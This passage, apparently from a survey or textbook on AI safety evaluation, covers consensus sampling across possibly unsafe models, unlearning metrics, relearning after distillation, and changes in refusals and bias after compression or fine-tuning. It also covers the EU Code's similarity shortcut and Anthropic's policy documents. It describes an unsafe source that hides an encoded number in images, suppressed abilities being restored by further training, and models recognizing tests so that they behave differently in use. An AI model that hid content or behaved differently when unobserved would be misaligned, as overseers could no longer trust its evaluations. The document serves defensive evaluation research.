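The method of Kalai and colleagues combines several models when no one knows which of them are safe. The developer assumes that at least s of the models are safe, then the software repeats these steps up to R times:

1. It picks a model at random and generates a response.
2. It computes the probability that every model assigns to the response.
3. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all of them.

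If the algorithm accepts no response within R rounds, it gives no answer. Suppose two of three models are safe. A response to which the three models assign probabilities of 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 has a 95% chance of acceptance. If the unsafe model assigns a response a probability of 0.3 and the safe models each assign it one in a billion, the chance of acceptance is one in 100 million.

The probability of a harmful response is at most R times the average probability for the s safest models. This bound holds for any definition of harm, including harms that no one can recognize by reading the response. The developer therefore needs models that are very unlikely to produce such harms, but doesn't need a filter that detects them.

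The main obstacle is that safe models may rarely agree. If two of three models are safe and have an overlap (one minus TV) of at least 0.2, the chance of no answer after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Getting this bound below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also allows up to 44 times the risk. For long responses, even two harmless models can have almost no overlap, so the method would nearly always give no answer. It seems better suited to yes-or-no decisions and other short answers.

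Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from 30 prompts, where one of three sources secretly encoded a 20-digit number in each image. Picking a source at random would produce such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, although with 30 prompts the true rate could be as high as 12%. It gave no answer for 37% of the prompts with one round, but answered every prompt with four. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The experiment confirms that the method can reject the unsafe source, but it does not test whether separately trained models would agree often enough for the method to give answers.

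*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes saving the rejected responses and sometimes returning one of them instead of giving no answer. Neither version helps if the supposedly safe models share a weakness, because an attacker's prompt that works on all of them can still produce a harmful response. The guarantee also applies to each prompt separately, so the risk adds up over repeated requests.

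## When a safety result for one model can be carried over to another

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can take weeks, so developers often test one version and apply the result to others. They may compress the tested model, fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) or replace it with a slightly newer one. Each time, they assume the new version is similar enough for the old result to hold.

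How similar two models must be, and in what way, for a safety result to carry over depends on the result. If testers found that a model refuses to help with weapons, the new version has to respond to such requests in the same way. If they found that the model could not help even after an attacker had trained it further, a new version could give the same responses before such training and still fail the test.

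### Scoring a model against one that never saw the data

Developers use unlearning to remove unwanted knowledge from a model without retraining from scratch. They usually judge success by comparing the unlearned model with one trained without the unwanted data. If the two give the same outputs, the developer might claim that the unlearned model is as safe as one that never had the knowledge.

*TOFU* (2024) tests unlearning methods with questions about invented authors. No real text mentions these authors, so a model can learn the answers only from the benchmark's training data. Researchers train one model on all the authors and another, the retrained model, only on the authors to be retained. They then apply an unlearning method to the first model and compare the result with the retrained model.

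For each question about a forgotten author, they compute a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) over several wrong answers, divided by P(correct answer)^(1/length)

Length is measured in tokens, so each term is a typical probability per token and long answers are not at a disadvantage. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.5, the ratio is 0.2, which suggests that the model contains information about the correct answer. If all the answers get 0.2, the ratio is 1. A ratio of 5 would also be suspicious, because a model without that information would not be expected to give the correct answer a lower probability than the wrong ones.

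The researchers then compare the two models' truth ratios with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible value, the test calculates each model's share of questions with a ratio below that value, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) explains that the benchmark's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of this test. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 counts as success.

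Forget quality is therefore the result of an equality test, and a small sample can hide a real difference (see the section on served models). If the largest gap is 0.2, the p-value is about 0.40 with 40 questions and about 0.0000002 with 400.

As a check, *TOFU* compares Llama-2-7B models trained on 90%, 95% and 99% of the data. The p-values range from 0.77 to 0.99, so the test correctly finds these models similar. But these p-values are higher than expected even for identical models, whose p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the samples were independent. This is probably because both models in each comparison answer the same questions, so their ratios rise and fall together. That would also make the test less likely to detect real differences.

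The test pools all the ratios without tracking which question each one belongs to, so it would find no gap between two models that had the same set of ratios on different questions. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality also depends strongly on whether testers use the original correct answer or a paraphrase, so a model may match the retrained one on one wording of a fact but not on another.

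*TOFU* has a second score, model utility, for the knowledge a model should keep. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, from three measures on each of three sets of questions, so a large loss in one area lowers it sharply. If eight of the numbers are 0.9 and one is 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.81, but the harmonic mean is 0.48.

### Matching outputs without losing the ability

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a near-perfect match in outputs is enough to carry a safety result from one model to another in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained an original model to have two abilities and a filtered model that never saw the data for one of those abilities.

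| | Language experiment | Arithmetic experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Ability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Original model's training | 1 billion tokens of each language | 1,000 steps on all four operations and English text |
| Filtered model's training | 1 billion tokens of English | 1,000 steps, with extra English text instead of multiplication and division |

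The language models had 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Lee and colleagues then trained two students to match the filtered model's outputs, one starting from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. The training texts covered both the ability to keep and the ability to remove, and the loss was KL divergence. It fell almost to zero for both students.

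Finally, they trained the filtered model and both students on the removed ability for 500 steps. They tried several learning rates, which control the size of each training step, and reported the best performance across them. The student that started from the original model's weights regained the ability much faster than the filtered model, while the student that started from random weights regained it about as slowly as the filtered model. KL could not have predicted this difference, since both students had nearly the same outputs as the filtered model before this training.

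An invented model with two weights shows how models that behave identically can respond differently to the same training. Its skill at a task is s × g, where s is stored knowledge and g is a switch. After unlearning, one model has s = 10 and g = 0. Another never learned the task and has s = 0.1 and g = 0. Both have a skill of zero, so every behavioral distance between them is zero. A training step changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the skill, and the effect of g is equal to s. With a step size of 0.05, g rises to 0.5 in the first model and 0.005 in the second, which raises their skills to 5 and 0.0005.

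To detect such a difference, a tester can train both models on the same data and then measure the distance between them. This distance depends on the data, the learning rate and the number of steps. An attacker might also find a better training method than the tester did. The tester still needs the filtered model for comparison, because any capable model can learn multiplication with enough training.

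This extra test matters most when outsiders can train the model, because its weights are public or the developer sells fine-tuning. If customers can only send prompts, the model's current outputs matter more, although an unusual prompt can sometimes bring out an ability that unlearning has suppressed. The experiment removed abilities that had taken up a large part of the original training, such as half of the language data, and narrower knowledge might be easier or harder to restore.

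#### Making the removal last

The randomly initialized student relearned slowly, so Lee and colleagues tested this kind of training as a remedy. They applied three ordinary unlearning methods, then trained a new network from random weights to match each unlearned model. The new networks relearned more slowly than the unlearned models, and in some cases almost as slowly as the filtered model. The weakest result was in arithmetic, where one unlearning method had produced a poor model to copy. That model scored 62% on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove, compared with 80% and 1.3% for another method.

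Because training a new network is expensive, they also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights with random noise and then repairing it by training it to match its undamaged version. To measure how well this works, they use performance after relearning:

robustness = (repaired − unlearned only) / (filtered − unlearned only)

For example, if relearning brings the unlearned model to 80% accuracy, the filtered model to 20% and the repaired model to 35%, robustness is 0.75. Adding more noise made the models more robust but made the repair take longer. At the strongest setting, the method matched the filtered model's robustness with 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain from scratch.

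The method also slowed relearning in a more realistic test with Gemma-2-2B and questions related to biological and cyber weapons. But it lowered the MMLU score by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suggest the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original training.

### Refusals and bias after compression or fine-tuning

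Accuracy and average KL, the usual measures for compressed copies, are poor measures of changes in refusals. Accuracy is measured on exam questions, few of which a model should refuse, and average KL hides rare changes. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a dangerous request, each response has 300 tokens, and the first token determines whether the model refuses. If compression cuts the probability of refusal from 99% to 50%, KL at that token is 0.64 nats. This adds only 0.000002 nats to the average KL, which for a good 4-bit copy is about 0.015 nats.

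It is better to send the same dangerous requests to both versions and count how many refusal decisions flip, because this measures the behavior directly. By the formula in the section on served models, a developer who expects 2% of decisions to flip and accepts at most a 0.5-point drop in refusals needs about 4,900 requests, a modest number for an automated test.

Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's responses, so there is less reason to expect safety results from before fine-tuning to hold. It can cause emergent misalignment (see the previous section), and it can improve behavior by one measure while worsening it by another.

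*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared social bias in 30 models on more than a million prompts. Many comparisons were between a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The paper used six measures: accuracy, a bias score, the spread of answers, the distance between answer counts, the share of biased answers that changed to "unknown", and the similarity of internal activations.

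One set of questions, BBQ, describes people from different social groups and offers a stereotyped answer, an opposite answer and "unknown". Some questions are ambiguous, so "unknown" is correct, while others contain enough information to answer. The bias score is

score = 100 × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers other than "unknown" − 1)

For ambiguous questions, the score is also multiplied by the share of wrong answers. A score of 0 is neutral, 100 is fully stereotyped and −100 is the reverse. The table compares these scores with activation similarity, which has a maximum of 1.

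| Model | Similarity of activations | Bias, ambiguous: base → tuned | Bias, clear: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.991 | 5.45 → 4.30 | 7.50 → 6.65 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.981 | 1.81 → 2.05 | 0.69 → 0.95 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.973 | −4.78 → −0.66 | −8.72 → −2.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.972 | 4.36 → 0.15 | 6.12 → −0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.941 | 0.08 → 0.18 | 6.83 → −2.02 |

A tester who carried over the base model's bias score would have been nearly right for the first two models and wrong for the others. Gemma 2 9B would have passed on ambiguous questions but not on clear ones. LLaMA 3.1 8B improved the most, with its score on clear questions falling from 31.37 to 4.78. But the smaller LLaMA 3.2 3B's score rose from 17.67 to 30.97.

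On ambiguous questions, LLaMA 3.2 3B changed many of its biased answers to "unknown", yet its bias score rose there too, from 11.95 to 15.71. This can happen if the remaining answers are more one-sided. For instance, a base model might give 55 stereotyped answers and 45 opposite ones, for a score of 10. If fine-tuning changes 15 of the stereotyped answers and 35 of the opposite ones to "unknown", 40 and 10 remain, and the score rises to 30. The tuned model gives fewer stereotyped answers, but they make up 80% of its definite answers, up from 55%. Which change matters more depends on whether the user cares about the number of harmful answers or the balance between stereotyped and opposite ones.

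The distance between two models' answer counts can be small even when many answers have changed. Suppose a base model gives 20 stereotyped answers, 15 opposite ones and 65 "unknown", and its tuned version gives 8, 7 and 85. The cosine distance that Jeong and colleagues use is only 0.03, yet 20 of the 35 biased answers, or 57%, changed to "unknown". On BBQ, they found that some base and tuned models looked almost identical by cosine distance despite many such changes.

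Results also depended on the question set. Models that had seemed neutral on BBQ often showed a preference on UnQover, a second set that offers only two people to choose from and no "unknown" option. GPT-4o mini, for example, frequently answered "unknown" to BBQ's ambiguous questions about gender but favored women on UnQover. Jeong and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mostly teaches models to avoid answering instead of removing the underlying bias. The UnQover results are good evidence for this, but the high similarity of activations is weaker evidence because it reflects everything a model represents about a prompt, and bias may be only a small part of that.

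### What the EU's code accepts as similar

European law lets developers use one model's safety assessment to reduce the work of assessing another. The AI Act requires companies to manage "systemic risks" from the most advanced general-purpose models, such as the risk that a model helps with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one voluntary way to meet these duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led the chapter's drafting said they expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

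Under the Code, a developer can compare a new model with a "safe reference model". A model qualifies as a reference if it has passed a full risk assessment and the EU's AI Office has received the report. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can qualify without this assessment. In both cases, the developer must know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

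The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets all the conditions in the table.

| Condition | What the developer examines | Inputs | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No materially different way for the risk to arise | Scenarios that the developer can reasonably foresee | None required | "Materially different" |
| No higher scores than the reference model | Results on up-to-date, "light-weight" benchmarks | Benchmark questions | "Negligible" error, plus minor increases that do not materially raise the risk |
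| No known difference likely to raise the risk | Architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safety measures and similar features | None specified | "Material increase" in risk |

A developer whose model meets these conditions can skip several steps:

- testing by independent outside experts before release
- free access for outside experts after release, including to a version with the fewest safety measures
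- publication of a summary of its safety report
- an updated report every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified

The developer still has to run its own evaluations and explain to the AI Office how the model meets the conditions. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes the exemption from outside testing as covering a model "already proven comparably safe". This is stricter than the Code's wording, which leaves the judgment to the developer and calls for a justification rather than a proof.

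#### How strict the conditions are

The benchmark condition allows a new model to score much lower than the reference model, but not noticeably higher. This makes sense for dangerous abilities. But a task score is weak evidence of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so a new version could score the same and be easier to misuse. A report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes using safety benchmarks alongside measures of capability, which could help detect such a change.

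The Code does not give a number for a "negligible" margin, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the reference and is tested on ten benchmarks with independent random errors. If the margin is one standard error, the new model will exceed it on at least one benchmark 82% of the time. With two standard errors, this falls to 21%. But on a 200-question benchmark where 10% of answers flip between correct and incorrect, two standard errors is 4.5 points, enough to hide a real increase in ability. The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, which should make the test stricter when a benchmark is small, but it does not explain how to combine the two margins.

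The condition about known differences is supposed to cover what the benchmarks miss. The student that Lee and colleagues made from the original model's weights had almost the same outputs as the filtered model, so benchmarks would probably not have distinguished them. The condition would exclude this student, because its developer would know that it had once learned the removed ability and could now foresee that someone might restore it. But a developer who had not looked for such a difference might honestly report that none was known.

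Under the Code, a new model that skipped part of the full assessment does not seem to qualify as a reference for the next one. This limits gradual drift, because developers have to compare the next model with one that completed the assessment or was on the market before the Code, so small differences cannot add up over a long series of models.

#### Why allow a shortcut at all

Full testing takes time and skilled people. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of systemic risk. A company that updates its model every two weeks could not finish one evaluation before the next update was ready. Delaying an update that fixes a way around the model's safeguards could also make users less safe. Outside experts may learn more from a new, more capable model than from another copy of one they have already tested.

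The case for carrying over a safety result is strongest when the second model is a compressed copy of the first and the result concerns what the model is unable to do. If experts have found that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, a compressed copy with slightly lower scores probably cannot either. The same reasoning does not work for refusals, since a less capable copy can also be worse at refusing. Evaluators could reasonably carry over the results of the expensive evaluation of dangerous abilities and repeat the cheaper tests of refusals and resistance to attack.

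### How Anthropic relates new models to earlier results

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used a different shortcut. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, allowed it to release a model with existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds for stronger safeguards. This rule compares a model with a fixed level of danger rather than with another model. Like comparison with a fixed reference model, it limits gradual drift, but it depends on tests that can show how close the model is to the threshold.

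The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is less specific about such tests. The company writes that it cannot yet specify in detail, in advance, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. For the industry as a whole, it suggests that a developer might write one analysis for "a broad category of models" instead of one for each release. This could work well if the analysis sets a limit that holds even for the most capable model in the category. The recommendation does not specify which inputs or outputs to examine, or how different the models in a category may be.

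Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment (harmful goals or tendencies that the developer did not intend) is very unlikely to be widespread and undetected in the company's models. It bases this partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models, and also on deliberately adversarial training experiments, the way the current models were trained and a direct assessment of those models. Combining this evidence is safer than relying on similarity between models alone. The report lists two limitations that matter for any such comparison. A model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If they do, two versions could behave the same in tests and differently in use.

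Some risks don't depend on how much one model differs from another. Anthropic would consider its threshold for AI research that speeds up AI progress met if, for example, it observed or expected progress at double the normal rate and AI-automated research was a plausible cause. If a normal year's progress improves models as much as a ninefold increase in computing would, a year at double the rate would match an 81-fold increase.

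*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic reached different conclusions about this threshold in two documents in November 2026. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic stated with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. In a financial filing the next day, it stated that the company had met it, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns one model and the second concerns the company's research as a whole. Comparing each new model only with the last could easily miss this kind of risk, since the differences between successive models might be small even if new models came out twice as often.
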